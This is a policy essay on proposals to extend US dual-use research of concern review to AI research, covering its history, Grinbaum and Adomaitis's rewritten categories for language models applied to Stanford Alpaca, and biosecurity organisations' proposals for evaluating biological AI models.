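# Policy Proposals to Extend Dual-Use Research of Concern Review to Artificial Intelligence Research

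## What dual-use research review is, and which AI research it could reach

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life sciences research whose results others could use to cause serious harm. For example, studying how a virus becomes resistant to a drug helps doctors prepare for resistant strains, but the findings could also help someone create a strain that the drug cannot stop. From 2012 the United States required federal agencies to look for such projects in the research they funded. From 2015 it also required universities and other institutions to review them, both before and during the work. Since 2023 academics, biosecurity organisations, governments and international bodies have proposed similar review for artificial intelligence research. Some proposals cover AI tools that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, and others cover large language models, the general-purpose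 systems behind chatbots. How much of the procedure could apply to either depends on its details, including the official definition of DURC.

### Definition, effects and agents

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University traced the history of dual-use research review at a workshop on in silico (computer-based) research. Her account appears in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described seven activities that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The government then set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In the early 2010s, researchers identified mutations that could let highly pathogenic avian influenza pass between mammals through the air, and scientists argued over whether publishing the work would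 give malicious readers instructions for causing harm. In 2012 the government issued its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, which adapted the advisory board's definition of such research.

Under that definition, DURC is life-sciences research that, "based on current understanding", can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that others could directly misapply. The misuse must pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, farming, animals, the environment, national security or materiel (which includes food, water and supplies).

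The qualifiers matter because much biological research produces something that could be misused. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, acknowledged this in its guidance for institutions, *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014). "Directly" excludes findings that are many steps from a weapon. "Current understanding" makes the judgement depend on what scientists know at the time, so a project can become DURC, or stop being DURC, without any change in the experiments.

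DURC review also covers research information. Older US rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, already required FBI checks on staff and physical security for laboratories. But as NIH pointed out, those rules do not apply to research information, which can easily leave a locked laboratory in a paper or a data file. DURC review's coverage of information probably explains much of its appeal to people who worry about AI, since a trained AI system is also a file that people can copy.

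The government did not ask institutions to apply the definition to all of biology. A project came up for full review only if it had, aimed at or was reasonably likely to have at least one of seven effects involving a pathogen or toxin (an "agent", in the language of the policies). In general terms, the work:

- makes the agent more harmful;
- weakens immunity or a vaccine's protection against it, with no clinical or agricultural reason for doing so;
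- makes it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or escape detection;
- makes it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changes which species or tissues it infects;
- makes a population of hosts more susceptible to it;
- recreates a listed agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

The project also had to involve one of 15 agents on a fixed list, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, botulinum toxin, highly pathogenic avian influenza and the viruses that cause smallpox. No coronavirus was on the list. A committee had to review a project against the definition only if the project met both tests.

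Officials kept the scope narrow because this kind of review would be new to many institutions, and they promised to consider widening it later. In its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) counted 18 public comments on whether to widen the scope. Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured expansion. One commenter wanted to drop the list of agents and review any research with one of the seven effects. That suggestion looks more interesting now than it probably did then, because a computer program need not involve any agent.

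Three policies made up the early system. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to search their own portfolios, agree safeguards with researchers and send the White House counts of the projects they found. The *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) kept the same agents and effects and added duties for research institutions from September 2015. In January 2017, OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) recommended separate review for research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. The guidance had no list of agents, so reviewers had to judge the organism's expected properties.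 It did not bind agencies, but an agency that followed it could lift its October 2014 moratorium on certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, set up such a review the same year under its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was to supersede all of these, and another US policy followed in July 2026.

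### One project from start to finish

Suppose in 2016 a virologist at an American university holds an NIH grant to study how highly pathogenic avian influenza might become resistant to a new antiviral drug. That virus is on the list, so she must notify the university's review committee, the institutional review entity (IRE), as soon as her work involves it, however harmless she thinks the experiments are. She includes her own view of whether any of the seven effects applies, and here one plainly does. NIH told investigators in the official companion guide, *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), to keep asking whether any of them applies throughout a project, including when they write progress reports or present findings.

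Review therefore starts with researchers reporting their own work. The 2012 policy also requires NIH to screen proposals and progress reports, and NIH can tell a university that it disagrees with the university's decision.

The committee needs at least five members, who together have enough expertise to judge the dual-use potential of the university's life-sciences work. Anyone who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it cannot take part in the review. The university may use its existing biosafety committee, or one run by a neighbouring institution or a company. The members confirm that the virus is on the list and then decide for themselves which effects apply. If they had found none, the review would have ended there. They find one, so they assess the risk of misuse and decide whether the project meets the definition. The university must report the result to NIH within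 30 days, whatever they decide. NIH warned that this judgement requires speculation about how somebody might misuse the information, and that committee members may have more practice in assessing the benefits of science than its risks.

If the committee decides that the project is DURC, the virologist can appeal within the university, but she should not run the experiments until NIH has approved a risk mitigation plan. The committee weighs the expected benefits against the risks, and the university has 90 days from the decision to send NIH a draft plan. NIH then has 60 days to finalize it, so the two deadlines allow about five months in total. In 2012, the U.S. government suggested measures such as changing the experiments, tightening containment, checking that an existing treatment works against the altered agent, and deciding what the researchers publish, where, when and how widely. Here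 the plan might call for testing the altered virus against an older drug and including the result in the published paper. As a last resort, if such measures are not enough, the agency can classify the work, withhold funding or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily. NIH expected most DURC to go ahead with suitable safeguards. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year.

The university complies to protect its federal funding. It certifies its compliance when it applies for federal life-sciences funds, and a breach can cost it that grant and other life-sciences grants. The U.S. government also extended the rule to privately funded work on the 15 agents if the institution received some federal money for life-sciences research. American institutions without such money had no duty under the policy, but the government strongly encouraged them to set up their own review. The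 Congressional Research Service explained in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) that policies of this kind lack the force of law, become mandatory in practice through the terms of grants and contracts, and generally do not cover privately funded research.

### Three kinds of AI research

If the virologist never touches the virus and only uses a computer to predict which mutations would defeat the drug, she has nothing to report. The official definition of the life sciences included bioinformatics and modelling, but NIH told institutions in the companion guide that the review requirements did not apply to in silico experiments on the biology of the listed agents. The exclusion was deliberate. The government had asked the public in 2013 whether to include such experiments. OSTP counted two comments in favour and two requesting more guidance if the scope grew, and it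 left the scope unchanged. A computational project could therefore fit the definition of DURC and still no one would have a duty to review it. If the virologist then made one of the predicted mutants in the laboratory, the ordinary review would begin.

When people propose dual-use review for "AI research", they sometimes mean in silico biology, although much of it uses no AI. Scientists in this field use computation to answer a biological question, producing a prediction or a simulation. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for instance, built EpiCast, which simulates the spread of respiratory disease and informed decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos told the National Academies workshop that such simulations can trace transmission paths and show how interventions fail, which creates some potential for misuse, especially because most journals require authors to release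 their models or code.

Building a biological AI model differs from running an experiment because it produces a tool that other scientists can apply to proteins its makers never considered. RFdiffusion generates new protein structures, ProteinMPNN assigns amino acids to a desired structure, and RoseTTAFold predicts a structure from a sequence. A committee that reviews an experiment can examine a protocol and an expected result, but to review a tool it would have to imagine who might use it and for what.

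It is debatable whether anyone could "directly" misapply such a tool. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology argued at the workshop that AI designs are hypotheses on a computer, and that they become a worry as biological agents only when someone makes them. She thought the need to filter and test designs in a laboratory probably limited the risk for now, and that the tools could not manage complex tasks, such as making a highly transmissible virus, because the data did not exist. A strict reader of the 2014 definition might conclude on those grounds that no such model is DURC, but the argument depends on what the tools could do in 2025, and Stuart herself wanted scientists to watch them closely. One participant suggested that experts should review a model before publication if it can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity. This rule would not need updating each time the tools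 improve.

The usual safeguards are also poorly suited to tools. Stuart raised the option of releasing a model while withholding certain data, but said this would make the model less useful for developing countermeasures and that a determined person could retrain it on other data.

Research on general-purpose models lies furthest from the life-sciences rules. A company that trains a language model on a large body of text is not doing life-sciences research, even if the model answers virology questions well. Some cases are less clear. A chart in the National Academies proceedings gives large language models as an example of "AI-enabled biological tools", and a laboratory that fine-tunes a language model on virology papers would be hard to classify. Funding matters as much as subject. The 2014 policy counted companies as institutions, but it bound an American company only if it took federal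 life-sciences money and worked with a listed agent. The largest language models come from companies that mostly spend their own and their investors' money. To cover them, a government would need a new definition of covered research and a source of authority other than biology grants.

### Five questions for every case

Any review scheme, whether for viruses or software, has to answer five questions. The answers that worked in theory for the life sciences cause problems at different points when applied to AI.

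1. What triggers review? In 2014 it was a listed agent together with one of seven effects, and in 2017 the expected properties of a pathogen. AI research may involve no pathogen. The trigger could instead be the data that developers train on, the computing power they use, the subject of the project or the abilities of the finished model, and each choice would catch different people.

2. Who identifies the work? The life-sciences policies relied mainly on the investigator, who at least knows which organism is in the freezer. Institutions also had to train staff who worked with the listed agents. A machine-learning researcher may have had no such training, and may not know that a model has picked up a dangerous skill until somebody tests for it.

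3. Who reviews it? Under the 2014 policy a local committee did so, with the funding agency above it. HHS in 2017 used a department-level group with members from biosecurity, law, ethics, public health and several other fields. Neither policy called for anyone who understands AI.

4. At what moment? The HHS group looked at a proposal after other scientists had found it sound and before any money went out. The 2014 review came before the experiments and then at least yearly, and the plan also governed publication. Developers of an AI model could face review before training, after training (when they can test what it does) or before release. A check at the journal may come too late, because researchers also share models through preprints, code repositories and online services, and nobody can reliably recall a model that others have downloaded.

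5. What gives the review force? In the life sciences it was a funding condition. For AI it could also be a statute, a contract with whoever supplies the data, a journal's rules or the researcher's own goodwill. A government that relies on funding conditions will reach university laboratories far more easily than private developers.

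## The proposal to rewrite the review criteria for large language models

Two ethics researchers at CEA-Saclay, a French public research centre, made the most literal attempt to bring AI under this kind of review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) released *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* as a preprint in May 2023, and the journal version appeared in 2024. The paper rewrites each of the seven effects that bring a pathogen experiment up for review so that it applies to AI systems that generate text, images or code. It proposes that "powerful" generative AI research, including work on language models, count as DURC. It does not say how powerful a model has to be, which makes its categories hard to apply.

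Grinbaum and Adomaitis based their case largely on how accessible language models had become. Small groups had begun to build capable models cheaply with standard tools. They saw a parallel in synthetic biology, where a public registry of standard biological parts had made do-it-yourself work much easier. They found nuclear energy a worse comparison because uranium and plutonium are rare, international bodies monitor them, and doing harm with them takes a government's resources. Individuals, laboratories and companies can all work with language models.

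### Two meanings of "dual use"

"Dual use" has an older meaning in export-control law. The US Export Administration Regulations apply the term to items with civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. The Manhattan Project, which led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb, is the classic example.

DURC concerns a conflict between the benefits and dangers of the same research, whether or not the military is involved. Grinbaum and Adomaitis gave the example of the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. These scientists described their motive as historical curiosity, then added late in revising their paper that the work would help protect people against future pandemics.

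Grinbaum and Adomaitis also rejected the loosest definition of dual-use, which covers any technology that people can use for good or harm. They noted that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, but that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggested requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. Including negligence extends the definition to unintended harms, which several of their rewritten categories describe.

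The two meanings lead to different controls. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, worry about the military use of AI research and take nuclear non-proliferation and biomedical ethics as their models. They would give institutions a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. DURC review covers the inquiry itself and can limit what researchers publish. European universities are still asking which meaning applies to them. In May 2026, the League of European Research Universities urged the European Commission to explain what it means by "research with dual-use potential" and how the phrase relates to export control, according to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026).

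Grinbaum and Adomaitis took their definition from the National Academies report that followed the anthrax letters, and argued that nothing in it rules out information technology. This is true of the wording they quote, which begins with "research", whereas the US government's begins with life-sciences research. The quoted wording is also looser, because it covers results that others could directly divert *and/or* that could pose a threat, while the US policy requires both. This makes it easier to bring language models under review, but also harder to exempt any of them.

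### The seven categories, rewritten

One objection is that harmful pathogens usually exist in nature and AI systems do not. Grinbaum and Adomaitis replied that the bird flu variants scientists engineered to spread between mammals did not exist in nature either. They then worked through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2007 list. Its last item is broader than the 2014 policy's because it also covers making a novel pathogen.

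| Effect on a pathogen or toxin | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Makes it more harmful | People can use models for malicious purposes, such as persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| 2. Weakens immunity or vaccination | Models outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools, and put hard-to-spot errors into code, legal texts or medical statements |
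| 3. Makes it resist treatment or escape detection | Systems behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, and developers release them without enough protection against copying or attacks that extract information |
| 4. Makes it more stable or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious code or language, and they generate text faster than people can control its spread |
| 5. Changes which species or tissues it infects | Falling costs widen the range of people who can put models to malicious use |
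| 6. Makes a host population more susceptible | Professions and whole societies come to rely on models and trust their information sources less, so abuse does more damage |
| 7. Creates a novel agent or brings back an extinct one | Models develop new capacities that cause new kinds of harm, or help people apply known attacks in new ways |

Some of these translations are closer than others. The second category keeps the sense of the original, since watermarks and fact-checking tools protect people from disinformation somewhat as a vaccine protects them from a virus. The fifth category originally concerned a pathogen's host range, which determines who can fall victim to it, but the rewritten version is about who can carry out an attack. That may well be the more useful question to ask about AI.

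Each biological category in the table starts with a verb for something an experiment does to an agent, such as "enhances" or "alters", so a committee can compare the agent before and after. The rewritten categories mostly describe what language models in general can do, or how they are affecting society. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also drew a general conclusion, that research on language models and generative AI as a whole "can be considered as DURC", and did not use the categories to distinguish between projects.

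### Applying the categories to Stanford Alpaca

A committee would have to make that separation. Stanford Alpaca is a fair test because Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves cite it as a sign of how accessible the technology had become. In 2023, a Stanford group published a method for producing a small, capable language model that was cheap to reproduce. Suppose the university had asked a committee to review the project using the rewritten list.

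Category 5 applies most clearly. The project's main appeal was its lower cost, so more people could build a capable model, and some of them might use it for phishing. The committee could quantify this change. But under this category it would also have to flag nearly all research on making models smaller or more efficient, including the work on Google's Gemini Nano, which can run on devices with little computing power.

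The answer for Category 3 is partly yes. A team that publishes instructions for reproducing its model has not protected it against copying. The rest of the category, which covers unpredictable behaviour, applies to every model of this type.

Categories 2 and 4 work well when a project centres on a hostile technique. If the Stanford group had trained Alpaca to defeat watermark detectors or disguise malicious code, the committee would have recognised the effect at once, much as a biosafety committee recognises drug resistance. The group had no such aim, but the two categories also cover text that readers cannot tell from human writing, mistakes that are hard to spot, and output that arrives faster than anyone can check it. Almost any useful chatbot will qualify on those grounds.

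The other three categories do little to distinguish Alpaca from other language models. A model that writes fluent prose can write a scam, which is enough to meet category 1. Category 6 concerns society's growing reliance on AI, and no committee could trace that to one university project. Category 7 requires knowledge the committee would not have before the work began, since new capacities may appear only when somebody tests the finished model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that existing evaluations miss some potential misuses.

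Alpaca would therefore need review, as would almost any other language model. The same difficulty exists outside AI. According to *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021), a chapter in a book on research ethics, harms are so hard to predict that almost all research could seem to have dual-use potential. In the life sciences, the fixed list of agents excludes most projects before anyone has to consider harm, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis offer no substitute for it. They also leave unclear whether a project that fits a category must still meet the definition. If it must, Alpaca probably wouldn't need review, because a cheap chatbot that can draft phishing emails falls well short of a significant threat to public health or national security. Size could serve as another filter. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 applied the term "dual-use foundation models" only to models with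 at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is more than Alpaca had.

The categories would probably work better if they restored the comparison in the biological originals and were based on what a project lets people do that they could not already do with existing models. A group that repeated a known method would then have little to report, while one that gave a model a new ability to troubleshoot virology experiments would have a lot. Yet the rewritten categories omit help with biological weapons. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention that danger earlier in their paper, citing OpenAI and Anthropic, but their table concentrates on disinformation, cyberattacks and damage to language. This gap looks more serious now than it did in 2023. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concluded that general-purpose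 systems can give detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions and help troubleshooting experiments.

### Five recommendations and no committee

Having borrowed the life-sciences categories, Grinbaum and Adomaitis borrowed very little of the life-sciences procedure. They made five recommendations:

1. Test models for intentional abuse with standard benchmarks, have independent people probe them for unintentional harm ("red-teaming"), and publish the results alongside the model.
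2. Evaluate training data for bias and quality.
3. Add watermarks to AI output that users do not notice but that anyone can detect with a little effort, even after editing.
4. Avoid excessive filtering, which makes a chatbot's language bland and may do the same to the language of the people who use it.
5. Set out criteria for dividing responsibility among developers, users and everyone else involved.

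The first of these comes closest to a review. For Alpaca, it would have given some evidence on category 7, which a committee could not judge from a proposal. A life-sciences DURC committee may ask researchers to withhold details that could help an attacker, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis want the test results published. Publishing them would help users choose a model, but a detailed report of successful attacks could also help people repeat them.

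The watermark recommendation suits a company that runs its own chatbot better than it suits Alpaca, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that nobody can guarantee watermarks will work, but they consider them a necessary step.

They wanted responsibility to be shared by everyone from the programmers and the people who choose the training data to the companies that build products and the final user. They objected to a 2022 European Commission proposal that, as they read it, would make the manufacturer responsible for every individual output. They compared developers to parents, whose responsibility for their children has limits. Under that approach, the Stanford group would be responsible for what it published, but not for every scam that someone later wrote with it.

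None of the five recommendations creates a committee, a duty to report projects, a risk mitigation plan or a power to stop the work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis left these out deliberately. They thought that DURC status would not by itself require rigid regulation and might lead instead to voluntary commitments or an industry body. But they also doubted whether self-regulation would work in AI, since the companies have risky products to promote.

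### What Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede

The main advantage Grinbaum and Adomaitis claim is political. By treating language models as DURC, governments would acknowledge how much the technology affects society and create a setting in which to debate it. Responsibility for harm would be addressed systematically rather than case by case. They acknowledge that much of this value is symbolic. A label that covers the whole field may be good enough for that purpose, but it would not help a funder decide which grant to hold back.

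However, they listed many limits. Review could obstruct the online publication of models and make results harder to reproduce, and less established teams might struggle to comply. They also worried about the experience in the life sciences, where they thought the US advisory board's recommendations had failed to make a lasting impact on science, partly because scientists could hardly put the language into practice. Researchers had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. Germany and Austria also protect freedom of research in their constitutions, which limits how far their governments could go.

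Weighing risks against benefits is difficult in virology, where experts still disagree about how useful gain-of-function work has been, and it may be harder for language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that identified 21 types of harm, with no comparable way to quantify the benefits. The benefits are also harder to specify than those of a virology experiment, because developers do not build general-purpose models to solve one particular problem. A committee also cannot realistically assess effects that take decades, such as the influence of AI-generated text on a language and the values it carries.

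Grinbaum and Adomaitis's most damaging concession is that the major developers of language models do not depend on government grants, so the usual funding condition would not bind them. Developers can also move to another country or work in secret. The burden would fall on the academic teams that the two wanted to protect.

### Checks at the start of a project

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), Andreas Brenneis of the Technical University of Darmstadt focused more on procedure. He argued that because AI is so difficult to govern, checks should come early in the research process. He discussed language models and language processing in particular. He proposed risk assessments at the start of a project, checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they begin. Scientific communities would run much of this themselves. Research ethics committees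 would also assess dual-use risks, through a process that institutions adapt to AI, modeled on the ethics committees that review medical research.

This answers some of the questions that Grinbaum and Adomaitis left open. The researcher identifies the risk, and an existing committee reviews it before the work begins. A checklist might have prompted the Stanford group to ask who would benefit from a cheaper recipe. But a second check after training would still be necessary to catch abilities that the researchers did not plan.

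Ethics committees may not be able to fill this role either. Medical ethics committees were developed to protect patients and volunteers, so they would not normally review an AI project with no human participants. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* explicitly rejects the idea that ethics committees alone are responsible for approving dual-use work. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern*, published in *Research Ethics* in January 2026, examines whether current safeguards are enough. It starts from the agreement among scholars that everyone with a stake in DURC has ethical responsibilities, but that agreement does not by itself give anyone a duty to stop a project. Brenneis at least names a committee that could take on that duty.

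### Later proposals and adoption

In 2026 the idea reappeared in work on "AI scientists", systems that use AI models to propose hypotheses and plan or run experiments. Reviewers would examine research that an AI system carries out, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis were concerned with research that produces the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists "institutional dual-use review" among safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, along with tests before deployment, access for verified users, and screening by companies that synthesise materials. It also warns that human review may become perfunctory.

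*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) draws on biosecurity more directly, arguing that the field's history of governing dual-use research offers lessons for AI, including controls on access, publication norms and a research culture with procedures for responsible work. It also suggests that a person should have to authorise any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself. Institutional review boards, which oversee research on human participants, and commercial laboratories that run experiments remotely would adopt this as a minimum. Reviewers could apply this rule far more easily than the rewritten categories because it depends on specific actions, but it would not have applied to Alpaca.

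*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Google's account of one such system, discusses similar dangers but stresses technical safeguards for the near term. These include language models that judge both the user's request and the system's answer. Such automated checks can cover every request, which no committee could do, but they cannot decide whether the system should be built.

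As of October 2026, no university, funder or government appears to have adopted the categories that Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote. Germany and China have brought some AI work under research ethics review by other routes. The EU's AI Act places duties on general-purpose models, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis noted, but through AI regulation rather than research review. The United States has no comprehensive federal regime that requires review of frontier models before deployment or audits by outsiders, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The US policy of July 2026 mentions AI, but according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, which leaves out a project like Alpaca.

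## Biosecurity organisations' proposals for biological AI models, 2023 to 2025

Grinbaum and Adomaitis's rewritten categories covered almost every language model. Biosecurity organisations, which work to prevent epidemics and biological attacks, mostly started with biological AI models, a much smaller group of systems that learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences.

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) compared language models with biological AI models in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Language models can help people who have little scientific training. But according to NTI's summary of the report, they draw on widely available information, so they are likely to be most accurate about well-documented methods, and beginners may not notice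 fabricated information. Biological AI models still take technical skill to use, but some can design molecules that do not exist in nature.

Over the next two years, most of these organisations moved away from DURC's central procedure, in which a committee reviews a research project before it begins. They instead proposed testing finished models before release, and kept DURC's list of harmful outcomes to decide what to test for.

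### Why rules for language models fit badly

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 measures that governments and developers could take against misuse. It concludes that several of the rules then under discussion for large language models would not carry over to biology. Governments hoped to track powerful language models by the large amount of computing power needed to train them. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million to train. RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures, needed at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations (single arithmetic steps), which Moulange and colleagues priced at about $10,000. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required reports on biological models only above 10²³ operations, about 270 times as many as RoseTTAFold needed.

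Biological models also had too many developers to monitor. University laboratories and start-ups in many countries built them, whereas a few companies built the most capable language models. Developers of biological models often published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

Moulange and colleagues thought the US DURC policy could be a model for defining a "biological design tool of concern", because it describes what an experiment does to an agent, such as changing the species it infects, without naming any particular technology. They noted, however, that the policy itself was contested and under revision. They also suggested extending dual-use review to laboratory experiments that produce training data for risky models, such as measurements of how easily a virus spreads. This would be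 familiar work for a biosafety committee, which would have a laboratory and a pathogen to inspect. In 2026, a group of scientists developed the idea of controlling such data much further.

Moulange and colleagues listed neither idea among the seven measures they considered most promising. The seven included tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on who is using a model, and shared infrastructure where developers could host models securely. They argued that governments should concentrate on stages other than development, because it is hard to tell a harmful tool from a permissible one while it is being developed.

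### A university committee for models

The Federation of American Scientists' *Bio x AI* collects six proposals that the organisation chose in a competition soon after the 2023 executive order. The proposal by Oliver Crook, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, stayed much closer to the DURC procedure than Moulange and colleagues did.

Under Crook's scheme, a university group building a model that designs antibodies, for example, would complete a checklist in each of the research, development and deployment phases. It would state the model's size, computing use, training data and purpose, along with any possible misuse the group knew of and any steps it had taken to prevent it. A small committee from several disciplines within the university would review each checklist and recommend changes. If the committee could not judge the benefits, or the outcome was largely unpredictable,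 it would help the group adjust the plan. NIH and other funders would receive the checklists, signed by the university. Crook asked for $5 million for NIH to run the system, which would pay for staff, outreach, outside audits and a yearly re-evaluation of the checklists.

Crook wanted more public disclosure than the DURC policies required. Committees would post their proceedings, as biosafety committees do, and the checklists would become public when the project ended, so that outsiders could raise concerns. He made an exception for sensitive intellectual property but did not mention one for details that could help an attacker, which is a strange gap in a scheme meant to prevent misuse.

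The proposal's bigger weakness is its scope. To limit the workload, committees would consider only models that met the executive order's specifications or counted as DURC. But the 2014 DURC policy exempted computational experiments, and the order's training-compute threshold for biological models was far above what RoseTTAFold needed. Crook's committees would have had very few models to review unless universities applied the definition of DURC without the exemption.

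In the same collection, biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian used DURC differently, in a proposal for automated laboratories, where customers run experiments remotely or an AI system plans them. Operators usually have a person check each protocol already, to avoid running experiments that fail. She proposed official guidance on when a protocol also needs a dual-use check, with the categories in the DURC policy as a starting point. This would probably be easier to apply than a review of software, since an automated laboratory still carries out physical experiments on identifiable material.

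### Testing the finished model

Richard Moulange, who also worked on the 2023 paper, and Sophie Rose wrote their contribution to the collection for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They compared AI models to drugs and medical devices, which companies must show to be safe before the public can use them. They found no public evidence that anyone had tested a biological AI model for dangerous capabilities, although some companies had tested their language models. They therefore asked the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop such tests, at a cost of $2 million a year until 2030, plus $10 million a year for a secure environment to run them in. They did not propose requiring developers to submit their models, because they thought the government first needed the tests to know which models to regulate.

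In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study biotechnology and national defence, published *Policy Options for AIxBio*. One option was an independent group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would assess the risks of AI models for biology. Its members would understand both biology and computer science, and would work fast enough not to hold up research. Another option was for agencies to bring developers and journals together to write guidance on publishing code that people could use for harm. Commission staff presented these as ideas under consideration, and did not specify which models the group would examine or whether developers would have to cooperate.

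In April 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, NTI's biosecurity programme, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University responded to the interim report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu et al., 2024), they said their work on DURC had taught them to define clearly which risks should trigger extra oversight. They gave priority to two: AI that makes it easier to bring back pandemic viruses that are extinct or now exist only in laboratories, and AI that makes it easier to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic.

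Hopkins and colleagues proposed that the law require developers to test models with significant dual-use risks, and that a federal agency audit the results. They pointed out that it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit a model, or to act if it found one dangerous, so they also wanted the agency to tell Congress what new powers it needed. In a comment to NIST, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio likewise called for rigorous evaluation before deployment and specific guidelines for biological design tools.

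Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published the most developed version of the legal approach, *AI and biosecurity*, in *Science* in August 2024. They proposed legislation allowing a federal agency to require an independent evaluation of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release, and to impose safety measures if necessary. The requirement would apply whoever paid for the work. They dropped the funding condition that limits DURC because companies were building some of the best models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold series, and would probably build a growing share as training became more expensive.

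Bloomfield and colleagues cited DURC as a precedent for federal oversight, along with the rules on human participants and animals in research. To justify regulating private companies, however, they used the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which requires ethical standards in any human trial that supports a drug approval, including trials without public money. They also argued that voluntary testing would fall short because academics face pressure to publish quickly, model developers often know little about biosecurity, and nobody had agreed on a standard way to assess the risk.

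Of 59 publications describing biological models, 58% had at least one author in the United States, compared with 19% for the United Kingdom and 14% each for China and Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author. An American rule would therefore cover most of the largest models but would miss many of the smaller ones.

Moving the assessment to the end of the project solves a problem that DURC committees have always had. They must guess from a proposal what the research will produce, whereas an evaluator can run a finished model and measure what it does. The disadvantage is that a DURC committee can ask a virologist to change an experiment, but by the time a model is ready for release the developers have spent the money and may have shared copies with collaborators. Hopkins and colleagues made this argument against relying on journals' decisions about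 publication, because dangerous information has usually spread among collaborators and their devices by then, and publishers had often asked the government to decide earlier. They wanted officials to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funded or started the work, as experts had recommended for DURC, and to test the models before deployment.

A model can also change after its evaluation. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. They then published the weights, as academics normally do. Within weeks, other scientists had trained Evo further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues used the episode to show that further training often costs much less than building a new model, so oversight has to allow for it. Evaluators could do some of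 this extra training themselves before testing a model, so that they don't certify a version that its users could quickly replace.

A later paper, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, has the subtitle "upstream risk-benefit reviews", which suggests that some researchers have returned to the idea of reviewing a model before anyone builds it.

### From harmful outcomes to capabilities

Evaluators need to know what to look for when they test models. Bloomfield and colleagues thought officials could draw on experts' years of experience assessing pathogen research. Several of them then worked out the details in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which matches each category of dangerous research that US policy already recognised with capabilities an AI model might develop.

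Pannu and colleagues kept the harmful effects but dropped the list of pathogens, as one commenter had urged OSTP to do for laboratory research in 2014. Lists are clear, and they thought lists still made sense for controlling access to physical samples. But a model may produce something that isn't on any list, and modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms. They also worried that a list could make people feel safer than they should. US policy on the riskiest pathogen research was already moving in this direction. In 2024 it gave priority to experiments that could increase an agent's pandemic potential, whichever agent the researchers started with.

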